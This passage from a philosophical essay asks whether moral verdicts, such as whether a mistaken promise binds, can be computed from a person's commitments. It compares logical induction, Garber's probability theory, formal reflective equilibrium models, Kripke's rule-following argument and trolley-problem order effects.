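4. That is at least as good as a population in which some people have excellent lives and everyone else is at the lowest good level, by non-elitism.
5. That is at least as good as the population at the start, by non-sadism.

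The starting population would have to be better than itself. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes this as the general pattern of such theorems, in which the principles together force a cycle of outcomes, each better than the next.

At most four of the five conditions can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 4. Someone who gives each condition 0.90 has to lower the total by 0.50, and someone who finds them more convincing and gives each 0.98 has to lower it by 0.90. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, but his proof doesn't show which.

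Changing as few prices as possible would not be a safe rule either. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* tabulates the conditions behind six of these theorems, and egalitarian dominance is in all six. Lowering its price far enough would satisfy all six constraints, but egalitarian dominance is probably the condition most people would give up last.

Philosophers who know the proofs respond to them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sorts their responses into eight kinds, including new ways of adding up welfare, giving up transitivity, and accepting the conclusion. This disagreement means that the shared axioms don't determine which response a philosopher accepts. It doesn't refute the computation view, which allows different people to have different commitments.

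Even transitivity is disputed. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that the paradoxes show that "better than" is not transitive, while John Broome regards transitivity as part of what the words mean. A cautious encoder could take transitivity off the list and assign it a probability too. If that probability were 0.95, the four probabilities in Parfit's paradox would add up to 3.65. Since at most three of the four statements can be true, the total would have to fall by at least 0.65.

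Giving up the transitivity of "better than" may not help much. A person could then hold that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If they ought always to choose an outcome at least as good as every alternative, any choice among the three is wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, finds this implausible, because it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. He shows, without assuming transitivity, that the paradoxes return as conflicts between principles about what to choose.

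Translating principles into logic also forces choices that English leaves open. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes the Repugnant Conclusion in Isabelle/HOL, a computer program that checks proofs. The encoding distinguishes "better than" as a relation between statements from "better than" as a relation between whole possible worlds. According to the paper, focusing on the second relation suggests a less extreme response than giving up transitivity. Someone who uses "better" in ordinary English may have no view about which relation they mean.

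The axioms are good at exposing consequences that nobody had noticed. The same paper describes Gödel's argument for the existence of God, whose axioms contained an inconsistency that went unnoticed until a theorem-proving program, Leo-II, found it in 2013. Anyone who had accepted those axioms was in Mersenne's position, having made a mistake that more computation could reveal.

### Verdicts as data

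Since principles can't convey to the market how confident a person is, we might list the person's verdicts instead. This causes a problem when the person changes their mind, because a deductive process never removes a statement from its list. Suppose Ana decides on Monday that her promise binds her and on Thursday that it doesn't. If we list "the promise binds" on Monday, adding its denial on Thursday leaves no plausible world.

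Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that offers a partial way round this. Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on an extra assumption gives a logical inductor for the list with that assumption added. Ana could therefore leave "the promise binds" off the list, look at the prices on the assumption that it is true, and drop the assumption on Thursday. But her Monday verdict would then be only a supposition, with no effect on the market's unconditional prices.

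Dating the verdicts works better, because "On Monday Ana judged that the promise binds" stays true whatever she thinks on Thursday. The theory requires that some program could produce the list, and someone who regards Ana's thinking as computation can accept that.

Such a market could learn patterns in Ana's answers. Suppose she considers a new promise every day, without end, and each answer goes on the list some time after she gives it. If she always says that a mistaken promise binds when the other person couldn't have known about the mistake, traders who spot the pattern will profit until the prices reflect it. If she says yes to 30 per cent of some group of cases and no efficient method predicts which, the prices in that group will approach 0.30, just as prices approach 0.10 for claims that a remote digit of π has a particular value. This is close to Jackson's method of inferring people's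 implicit theory from what they say about cases.

Parfit's example shows the problem. Suppose a person judged on three successive days that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. The three dated sentences reporting these judgements are all true. A trader who sells a share of each at 90 cents takes in 2.70 dollars and owes 3 dollars, so the trade loses 30 cents, where before it made at least 70. Saying that someone made three judgements that can't all be right is not a contradiction, so the market gives the person no incentive to reconsider.

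The market also forecasts what Ana will judge, which is a different question from whether the promise binds. It might correctly price "on Saturday Ana will judge that the promise binds" at 0.95 because her neighbour is about to persuade her with a lie. Yudkowsky's second calculator answers this kind of question, for which any output is correct.

For the market to be about the promise itself again, we need a principle that connects verdicts with the truth. "Every verdict is right" leads to a contradiction as soon as Ana changes her mind. Suppose we instead add the principle that at least eight of a certain ten verdicts are right. The prices for "this verdict is right" must then add up to at least 8 in the long run. If three of the ten are the verdicts in Parfit's paradox, which can't all be right, then at most one of the other seven is wrong, and the prices of those seven must add up to at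 least 6 in the long run.

Someone still has to supply the figure of eight in ten, and Ana can't check it the way a thermometer maker can check a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known. She has no set of promises whose status she knows without relying on her own or other people's verdicts.

### The last verdict

A third encoding keeps the dated verdicts and adds a sentence about where they are going. Let a program stand for Ana's idealized reflection, in Christiano's sense, and have it print "yes" or "no" on each day of her thinking. The sentence to price, Y, is:

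There is a day n such that, on every later day m, the verdict is yes.

A second sentence states that the verdicts settle on no, and a third states that they never settle. Exactly one of the three is true, so their prices add up to 1 in the limit.

This removes some of the earlier problems. Ana can be wrong on Saturday, because her verdict that day may differ from the one she settles on. If her neighbour's lie misled her, later reflection can correct the mistake. She can also change her mind as often as she likes without making the list inconsistent.

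The drawback is that a share in Y may never pay out, because no finite record of verdicts can prove or refute Y. Ana might say no after a thousand days of yes, or settle on yes for ever after a thousand changes of mind. By contrast, one example would be enough to prove that an odd perfect number exists, and one counterexample would be enough to refute Goldbach's conjecture.

A proof could still settle the matter if the program were simple enough. For instance, if reflection meant going through a fixed list of 500 arguments once, the verdict couldn't change after the last one. If reflection is open-ended, there may be no proof either way, and the price of Y would then stay between 0 and 1 forever.

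Suppose that Ana's verdict is yes on every day after the 400th. As with the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of each daily "yes" on its own day approaches 1. Meanwhile Y might settle at 0.70, with 0.10 on a final no and 0.20 on endless wavering. The market's prices would then reflect near-certainty about each coming verdict but doubt that it was permanent. It seems sensible for people to view their own convictions in this way.

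No better method could remove this doubt in every case. Suppose a program guessed each day whether any given process will settle on yes, and its guesses always became correct eventually and stayed correct. We could then build a process that looks up the program's latest guess about that process, and prints "no" if the guess is that it will settle on yes and "yes" otherwise. If the guesses settle on "it will", the process prints "no" forever, and if they settle on "it won't", it prints "yes" forever. The program is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

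Human reflection presumably does not work this way, though a person who kept checking a forecast of their own final opinion and reacting against it would come close.

### A machine that can always revise its answer

Dai drew a related comparison in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes its answer and stops. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general machine that can edit what it has written. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the final version is correct, even if it never stops running. Someone watching it can't tell whether the current answer is the last one. Dai thinks philosophy looks much like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive and never know whether they have reached the right answer.

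He contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. A commenter on the essay attributed the difference to mathematicians having agreed on a small set of basic reasoning steps, so that anyone can check a proof one step at a time. Philosophers have no such set, and a new argument can undermine any step they propose. The commenter allowed that philosophy might rest on axioms that people don't yet have enough computation to reach, which would favour the first encoding. Alternatively, there may be only some opaque way of weighing arguments, with no axioms behind it. In that case we could do little more than record its outputs, as the other two encodings do.

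The comparison also shows a drawback of a logical inductor's caution. Suppose we somehow knew that a revisable machine would settle on the correct answer. A person who was always certain of its current output would end up certain of the correct answer, though they might be wrong many times first. If the axioms don't prove what the final output is, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, however long the machine goes without changing its answer.

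Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. The first proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and the second evaluates those already proposed. The third is a hidden state that affects how the person does both. Past arguments change this state. For example, reading Gettier might make someone quicker to think of counterexamples and less impressed by neat definitions.

A market of traders represents evaluation best. Each trader has a way of judging sentences, and the price combines their judgements. But in arithmetic, traders who judge well gain because the deductive process keeps settling sentences. If the list contains only a few principles, it settles hardly any ethical questions, so a trader with good moral judgement has little chance to do better than one with bad judgement, except by exploiting inconsistent prices. Listing dated verdicts lets traders gain, but it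 rewards them for predicting Ana's verdicts.

In the market, adding traders is only a crude counterpart to proposing arguments. The algorithm adds them in a fixed order, regardless of what anyone finds puzzling, and eventually includes every efficient betting strategy. A person thinks of only a few arguments, often prompted by the last one, and misses most of the others. The order of the traders could matter for exactly the questions that the axioms leave open, since nothing else fixes their final prices.

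The traders' wealth is the closest analogue to the hidden state. Traders who have done well can place larger bets, so past results change how the market evaluates new sentences. This captures someone learning to rely on a kind of argument that has worked before, but not someone changing their view of what counts as an argument working, because the rule for paying traders never changes.

With the third encoding, all three parts belong to the program that stands for Ana, and the traders bet on it from outside. They can use the program's hidden state if the list also describes its inner workings, but they have to guess that state if the list contains only Ana's verdicts. Dai raises the same difficulty about training a machine-learning system to imitate philosophers. The system might match everything they have said so far and still converge to different answers in the long run, and without a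 better understanding of philosophical reasoning, we would have no good way to find out beforehand.

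## Do other theories of limited reasoning fit philosophy better?

Ana has one promise to think about before her neighbour leaves on Saturday. To help her, a theory would have to let an argument change her mind without new observations, let her withdraw Monday's verdict on Thursday, and tell her something about this promise, not just about an endless series of promises. Logical induction lets proofs change its probabilities, but its list of proved sentences never shrinks and its guarantees concern long series. Other theories of limited reasoning make different compromises.

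### Learning that one thing follows from another

In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed a small change to standard probability theory. He kept the axioms but added sentences of the form "A entails B", and treated each as a further claim that a person can doubt and later learn. He wanted to explain how evidence that scientists already have can support a theory. Astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory didn't explain, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity did explain it. Physicists became more confident in general relativity, though they had learned nothing new about the orbit. On Garber's account, they had learned that the theory entailed the shift.

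Garber's main rule is that a person must give no probability to the combination of A being true, A entailing B, and B being false. Suppose Ana is inclined to accept the principle that a promise binds only someone who knew the relevant facts. She also thinks she was bound by a promise to look after her sister's dog, although nobody had told her that it needed an injection every morning. She hasn't worked out whether the principle implies that this promise didn't bind her. Here are some made-up probabilities, in per cent:

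| | The principle implies she wasn't bound | The principle doesn't imply this |
|---|---|---|
| Principle true, she was bound | 0 | 45 |
| Principle true, she wasn't bound | 5 | 5 |
| Principle false, she was bound | 30 | 8 |
| Principle false, she wasn't bound | 5 | 2 |

The zero comes from Garber's rule. Ana starts out 55 per cent confident of the principle. She then thinks it through and sees that the implication holds, which leaves only the column that adds up to 40. Her new confidence in the principle is:

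5 / 40 = 0.125

So it falls from 55 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and an argument alone has lowered her confidence about a single case, that she was bound, from 83 per cent to 75.

However, Garber's rule would also let her swap the 5 and the 30 in the two middle rows. Her confidence in the principle would then fall from 80 to 75 per cent, while her confidence that she was bound would fall from 58 to 12.5 per cent. The same argument would have led her to give up the verdict instead of the principle. People had this freedom with Parfit's paradox too, and Garber's rule doesn't reduce it.

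Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, concludes that three standard arguments for the probability axioms work, with some caveats, about as well for moral claims as for claims about the world. He allows that a set of probabilities may sometimes be a better model than a single one. If Ana couldn't choose between the two versions of the table, she could keep both. Her confidence in the principle would then range from 55 to 80 per cent before the argument and from 12.5 to 75 per cent afterwards, so she would have learned something but become less definite. Vallinder also argues that such ranges can stay the same however much evidence arrives, and that this happens more often than people had realised.

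Changing her mind back is harder. Once Ana gives the implication a probability of 1, the usual rule for updating can never lower it. This is awkward because derivations contain mistakes, as Wiles found. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule lets her stop short of certainty. Suppose she becomes 90 per cent confident of the implication. Her confidence in the principle is 12.5 per cent if the implication holds and 50/60, or about 83 per cent, if it doesn't, which gives:

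0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.833 = 0.196

If she later finds a gap in her reasoning and lowers the 90 per cent to 5 per cent, her confidence in the principle recovers to about 80 per cent. She can use Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other beliefs, but she has to decide for herself how much the gap matters.

Garber still assumes that people know everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so his theory can't describe Pettigrew's student, who was unsure of a formula until completing the truth table. Pettigrew instead starts from Hacking's personally possible situations. On his account, a person who learns a logical fact from any branch of logic removes the situations it rules out and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

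A person has to compute to keep their probabilities consistent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises this problem for many attempts to describe bounded reasoners, arguing that we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to obey laws that take computation to satisfy.

### Estimates that a later argument can overturn

Garber and Pettigrew don't say what probabilities people should start with. In mathematics there is often an informal way to choose them. For example, judging by its size alone, 2^67 − 1 had a 2 per cent chance of being prime. But Cole's facts about remainders imply that no prime below 1609 divides it, and numbers of this size that meet that condition are prime about 28 per cent of the time. Once Cole had searched up to sixteen million without finding a factor, the same method would have given about 63 per cent. Anyone who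 then heard of Lucas's proof that the number is not prime would have lowered their probability to almost zero.

Each of these estimates concerns one number and can go up or down in response to arguments. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general procedure for making them. The presumption of independence is the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess that further arguments could change. They listed some consistency properties it should have, but no existing candidate had them all.

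Ana has nothing like the known frequency of primes to start from, because nobody has counted how many mistaken promises bind the people who made them. She could count how often she judges that they do, but she would be relying on the judgments she is unsure of.

### Trusting the advice that pays

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of statements. An agent faces a series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never finds out what reward the other options would have given. In the paper's terminology, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and "promises" a reward.

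They call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record, the total of rewards minus promises in those tests, falls without limit.

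For example, suppose the agent can either take a fixed payment or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The payment varies from round to round. One hypothesis recommends taking the payment and promises exactly that amount. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the bet pays 0.5 on average, about 0.01 more than promised per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for any fixed promise below 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore end up at or above both 0.5 and the payment. To earn that much, the agent has to bet on the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above.

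Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance from time to time, so one that has lost everything eventually gets another test.

Ana could treat rules of conduct as hypotheses. Suppose the rule "keep every promise, even a mistaken one" predicts a reward of 0.8, and she rates the results of following it at 0.5 on average. The rule's record then falls by an average of 0.3 with each test, which gives her reason to stop following it. This describes well how people come to trust or distrust a way of thinking, and it doesn't require them to assign it a probability. But an argument doesn't count for or against a rule until Ana acts on it and sees how well that goes. And although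 her trust in a rule can recover, she can't revise the rewards she has already recorded, even if she later becomes ashamed of a choice she had enjoyed.

The choice of rewards can also decide a philosophical question in advance. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is right. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn to take only the closed box because doing so earns them more money. A defender of taking both would answer that the predictor is rewarding irrational people, so money is the wrong measure.

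Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory doesn't give practical odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and that no theory could. Their agents only have to learn in the limit, so Ana could do anything on Saturday without violating the theory's conditions.

### When the feedback itself may be wrong

Demski has also worked on reasoners that treat no feedback as final, under the name "learning normativity". He observes that what someone should do depends on their goals, their beliefs, and how they ought to combine the two. They may be unsure about all of these, and about how to handle that uncertainty. Demski wants a system that can learn and accept corrections at every level, without taking any level for granted.

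Suppose Ana tells such a system on Monday that her promise is binding. On Thursday she realises that her neighbour had been flattering her, and asks the system to give Monday's answer less weight. A week later she decides that the flattery made no difference. The system should be able to learn from all three remarks when to discount her answers. It should treat a definition of her values the same way. If someone defines them by idealized reflection, she can object that people might go mad if they thought for that long. The system should then try to work out what the definition was meant to capture.

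One commenter objected that any such system must run on some fixed rules, so it can't revise everything. Demski compared the fixed part to a computer's hardware, which stays the same but places few limits on which programs the computer can run. That seems a fair answer to the objection, but Ana would want some guidance on which program to run, and the hardware doesn't determine that. Demski proposed the idea as a direction for research. It describes Ana's changes of mind better than any of the other theories, but it doesn't yet give her a rule for calculating how confident to be.

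### Adjusting principles and verdicts in turn

Many philosophers would say that Ana should use reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described in the 1950s and John Rawls named in 1971. She starts with her verdicts, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever fits badly until the two agree. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned this method into a model that a computer can run.

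The model has a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and these may conflict as long as they don't include a sentence and its direct negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of theory and commitments on three measures, each of which is at most 1:

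- Account = 1 − (d/N)². N is the number of sentences, not counting negations. To find d, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
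- Faithfulness = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies.

In their examples, the total score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness. The person picks the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. They repeat these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

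One example has two principles, P and Q, and five other sentences, a to e, which we can think of as verdicts. P implies a, b, c and not-d, while Q implies c, d, e and not-b. The person begins by accepting Q, a, b and c. These are inconsistent because Q implies not-b.

P on its own is the best theory for these commitments. It implies a, b and c but contradicts Q, and the person has no view yet on P itself or on the claim d. The contradiction adds 1 to the quantity d in the formula, and each missing view adds 0.3, so that d is 1.6. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948, and the total score is 0.982. The person then accepts everything that P implies and rejects Q, which raises account to 1, lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980, and raises the total score to 0.998. If they had built their view on Q instead, they would have lost both a and b, and the total score would have been 0.992.

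This person has given up a principle because keeping it would have meant giving up two verdicts. Philosophers often do this, but none of the ways of applying logical induction to Ana's promise reproduced this kind of reasoning.

However, the model supplies all the arguments at the start, so nobody in it can discover halfway through that Q rules out b. Anyone who discovered this would have to add the argument and begin again. The person must also compare every possible theory and every possible set of commitments, which is hardly limited reasoning. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants, two of which change only one sentence at a time. According to their closing chapter, *Summary*, one reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences. With that many, the original model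 would have to consider about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. The two variants that change one sentence at a time avoid this, but they are less likely to find the best combination as the number of sentences grows.

### Where different people end up

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a forum comment from 2013, raises the possibility that a real person's conclusions keep changing forever as they go back over old arguments. The proof rules this out only when the pool of sentences and arguments and the way of scoring are fixed.

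The process can also stop before it reaches the best result. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, it reached the highest possible score 95 per cent of the time. Of those runs, 75 per cent ended in a full equilibrium, where the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

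Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on 26,000 random set-ups, using weights he chose because they often led to full equilibria. Just over half of the set-ups, 13,621, reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these reached only one. In the other 23 per cent of these, the same person with the same commitments, arguments and weights could end up in different equilibria, depending on how the model broke ties.

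Two people agreed less often. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of people who had the same arguments but different starting commitments, and who each reached exactly one full equilibrium. Both people reached the same equilibrium in only 648 pairs, or 27 per cent. Still, the process made more pairs compatible, meaning that they could combine their commitments without contradiction. Across a larger set of comparisons, the share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end.

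Critics of reflective equilibrium often say that it could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by trying all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments with each of 30 sets of arguments. With a typical set of arguments, about 870 of the starting sets led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria between them. So the method rules out most combinations of views but no single view, because for every sentence in the pool, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation.

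Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found less agreement with a different model. They simulated ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case has five features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, a person can change the central case, change the limit, postpone the case or ignore the intuition, but can't reverse an earlier verdict. When the ten people started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions. They converged well only when they had the same starting principle, order of cases, ranking of features, number of intuitions and way of handling conflicts.

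*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a later study by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which simulated people tell each other their verdicts. Groups that communicate more are more likely to settle on the same principle. This is encouraging for the method but less so for the computation view. If Ana reaches her neighbour's conclusion partly because he has told her his verdicts, their agreement doesn't show that her own commitments already contained that conclusion.

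### What each theory captures

| Theory | Can an argument alone change a view? | Can a person withdraw a verdict? | Does it help with a single question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and Pettigrew | Yes | Yes, if they were never certain | Yes, given starting probabilities |
| Heuristic estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes, given similar cases to count |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Only by way of rewards | They can stop trusting a rule but can't rescore a reward | No |
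| Learning normativity | Yes, in aim | Yes, at every level | Not yet |
| Formal reflective equilibrium | No, the arguments are there from the start | Yes | Yes, given weights |

Garber's theory best describes how someone notices a consequence of what they already believe, and the formal model of reflective equilibrium best describes what they might then give up, so it would be natural to combine them. Brun and colleagues report one attempt by Finnur Dellsén, in which a person is in reflective equilibrium when their probabilities are consistent and they accept exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory that those probabilities support most. This describes where a person should end up, but as Brun and colleagues note, someone still has to work out how a person with inconsistent beliefs could get there. Vallinder argues that a probabilistic account of that process would also have to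 let people become aware of claims they had never considered.

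## Do our concepts and values contain an answer to compute?

Each of these theories gives Ana a way to reason from her commitments, but she can reach an answer about her promise only if her commitments contain one. The fixed-answers claim is that they do. Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about this claim in 2012.

### Is ethics like mathematics?

Yudkowsky had written that "morality is logic". In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Dai replied that moral reasoning is more like literary criticism than mathematics. A mathematician who has checked a proof in a consistent system needn't worry that someone will later prove the opposite. Ethics has no proof checker, and people can often rework a moral argument to support the opposite conclusion.

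Dai gave two essays as examples, Yudkowsky's *Circular Altruism* and his own *Shut Up and Divide?*. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone feels inclined to pay 100 dollars to save one stranger but only 200 dollars to save a million. They might multiply the first figure and conclude that they should pay vastly more to save the million. Or they might divide the second and conclude that each stranger is worth a fiftieth of a cent to them, so 100 dollars was absurdly generous. Both calculations are correct, and the person still has to decide which feeling to trust.

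Dai suspected that someone thinking about fairness may just be taking a random walk, moving between conclusions according to which arguments they happen to meet. If so, the order of the arguments could affect where they end up. Suppose Ana hears two arguments about whether a promise based on a mistake is binding. On the first, a promise gives the other person a right, and people don't lose rights because of someone else's mistake. On the second, a promise is a kind of consent, and mistaken consent doesn't count. Whichever argument she hears first convinces her, and she then finds a way to answer the other. Someone with a complete description of Ana's brain could predict her verdict for each order, but could not say which verdict was the answer to her question.

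One commenter compared present-day moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, the followers of the Greek philosopher Pythagoras. The Pythagoreans had no strict definition of a number and split into camps over whether irrational numbers exist. Their answers to some problems may well have depended on their mood or on how someone put the question. But people could still reason carefully about numbers, as Euclid later did. Ethics may likewise allow careful reasoning that no one has yet worked out.

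Yudkowsky's clarification was more modest than his slogan. He used "logical" to mean reasoning that narrows down a range of mathematical models, as opposed to reasoning that picks out part of the physical world. He said his own moral arguments mostly appeal to unstated reasons for acting that he hopes other people share, and he didn't claim to derive moral conclusions from axioms. He did claim that these reasons for acting, and any idealized version of them, have an "effective description", which roughly means that someone could in principle write them down as a procedure without relying on the reader's moral sense to fill the gaps.

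Dai thought this claim was either too weak or too strong. If it means only that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, the same is true of literary criticism. If it means that people's reasons amount to a consistent set of axioms not yet written down, nobody knows enough to say so.

He also replied to the comparison with early mathematics that mathematicians can deduce things about a term once they have made it precise, but making it precise takes a different kind of reasoning. This is a serious problem for the computation view. If several precise definitions of a binding promise fit Ana's use of the words equally well, she has to pick one before she can start deducing. Dai added that people looking for the correct theory of rational choice have the same difficulty, but they can expect that theory to be fairly simple, which helps them search, while human values may have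 no simple description. He claimed only that careful moral reasoning may turn out to be impossible, not that it is.

Another commenter defended something close to the computation view, in which moral words refer to a mathematical object, but only people's intuitions contain a reference to it. Moral philosophers therefore have to reason about it much as computer scientists did when they came to believe, without a proof, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Dai asked how anyone could define this object. The commenter suggested that it is whatever a person would say after hearing every possible moral argument. Dai objected that a person who knew this definition could say anything and be right, as with Yudkowsky's second calculator.

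The commenter replied that the definition is only a way for outsiders to find the object. The person has to keep using the reference already in their head. If "foobar" means the set {1, 2, 3}, it still means that even if the person is going to say {4, 5, 6}. This works if the person's head contains a definite reference. The commenter admitted that it might not, because hearing an argument could randomly change what the person was talking about.

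### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asked what could make a term's reference definite. He took up an argument he had found in reading Ludwig Wittgenstein and applied it to arithmetic, where meanings seem as clear as they ever are.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

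x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done so far fits quus as well as it fits plus. If you meant quus, you should have said 5, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer. If you reply that you were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps, combining them and counting the result, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count".

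A defender of the computation view would say that you were disposed to answer 125. One of Kripke's two objections to this is that anyone's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to give any answer to sums that involve them. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers would fit all your dispositions.

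His other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. Some unusual function matches all of this person's answers, so if dispositions determine what people mean, the person means that function and has never made a mistake. To count 115 as an error, we must already know that the person meant plus.

We could ask instead what the person would say with unlimited memory and no lapses of attention. Kripke replies that nobody knows what would happen to a person whose brain we had enlarged that much, and that they might go mad. If we stipulate that they would calculate the function they had meant by "plus", we assume what we wanted to explain. The same objection applies to idealized reflection, which also starts with an actual person and removes their limits and mistakes.

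Ana's case raises the same problem without a rule as strange as quus. Suppose she has judged forty mistaken promises, and two principles fit all forty verdicts. Under the first, a mistaken promise binds if the other person didn't know about the mistake, while under the second it binds only if they couldn't easily have guessed. Her neighbour didn't know about her mistake but could easily have guessed, so her promise about Saturday binds under the first principle but not the second. Any verdict she gives now will fit one of the principles, but it might be a slip, like forgetting to carry when adding.

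Few philosophers believe that nobody means anything by "plus", so Kripke's argument may seem to prove too much. The defender could say that whatever makes 125 correct will settle Ana's case too. David Lewis proposed that some functions are more natural than others, and that people mean the most natural one that fits their usage well enough. This works well for arithmetic, because addition is far simpler than quus. It helps less with values if, as Dai suggested, human values have no simple description. The best account of Ana's values might then contain many odd exceptions, and simplicity would be a poor guide to whether an odd verdict of hers is an exception or a mistake.

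The same problem arises when we ask what a machine computes. Take a small circuit with two input wires and one output wire, each with either a low or a high voltage:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Low |
| High | Low | Low |
| High | High | High |

If high stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low stands for "true", it computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is. The physical facts about the circuit fit both readings.

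An engineer can say what a machine was intended to compute. Yudkowsky explained a calculator's errors in a similar way in 2008. A calculator hit by a cosmic ray still obeys the laws of physics while departing from the model its user had in mind. But nobody designed Ana with a model in mind. A commenter pressed Yudkowsky on what would make one idealization of a brain's activity the right one. Suppose arguments could correct a man called Bob in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then keep whatever anyone said. Which conclusion belonged to his morality all along?

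### Cats that come back to life

Even someone who dismisses quus may accept that some concepts don't settle every case. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined saying that there is a cat next door, and then watching the animal grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. As with Eriksson and Francén's floating chair, nobody has a rule ready for deciding whether it is still a cat. Waismann called this feature of words their open texture.

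Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People hesitate over whether to call a small pile of sand a heap, and they could stop hesitating by agreeing on a number of grains. Ordinary cats cause no such hesitation, but however carefully we define "cat", we can't foresee everything that might happen, so there may always be some possible animal that the definition doesn't settle. He thought most words for things in the world were like this.

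Suppose Ana's phone answers messages for her, and it replies "Yes, of course" when her neighbour asks for a lift. Has she promised? She learned the word "promise" when people had to say or write their promises themselves. Her views about fairness and about what people may rely on might still settle whether she has promised. If they don't, she won't find an answer by computing for longer. This is a much smaller threat than Kripke's because it doesn't affect ordinary promises, but philosophers spend much of their time on cases nobody had thought about before.

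### Asking philosophers in a different order

If a person's commitments determine a verdict, it shouldn't depend on which story the person read a minute earlier. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this with the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the Push version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path.

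In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers give steadier answers than other people, and found that they did not. Among philosophers, 54 per cent of those who saw Switch first rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 73 per cent of those who saw Push first. The shift was about the same size among other academics (55 to 71 per cent) and people outside universities (53 to 68 per cent). People who have just condemned pushing the man also tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly.

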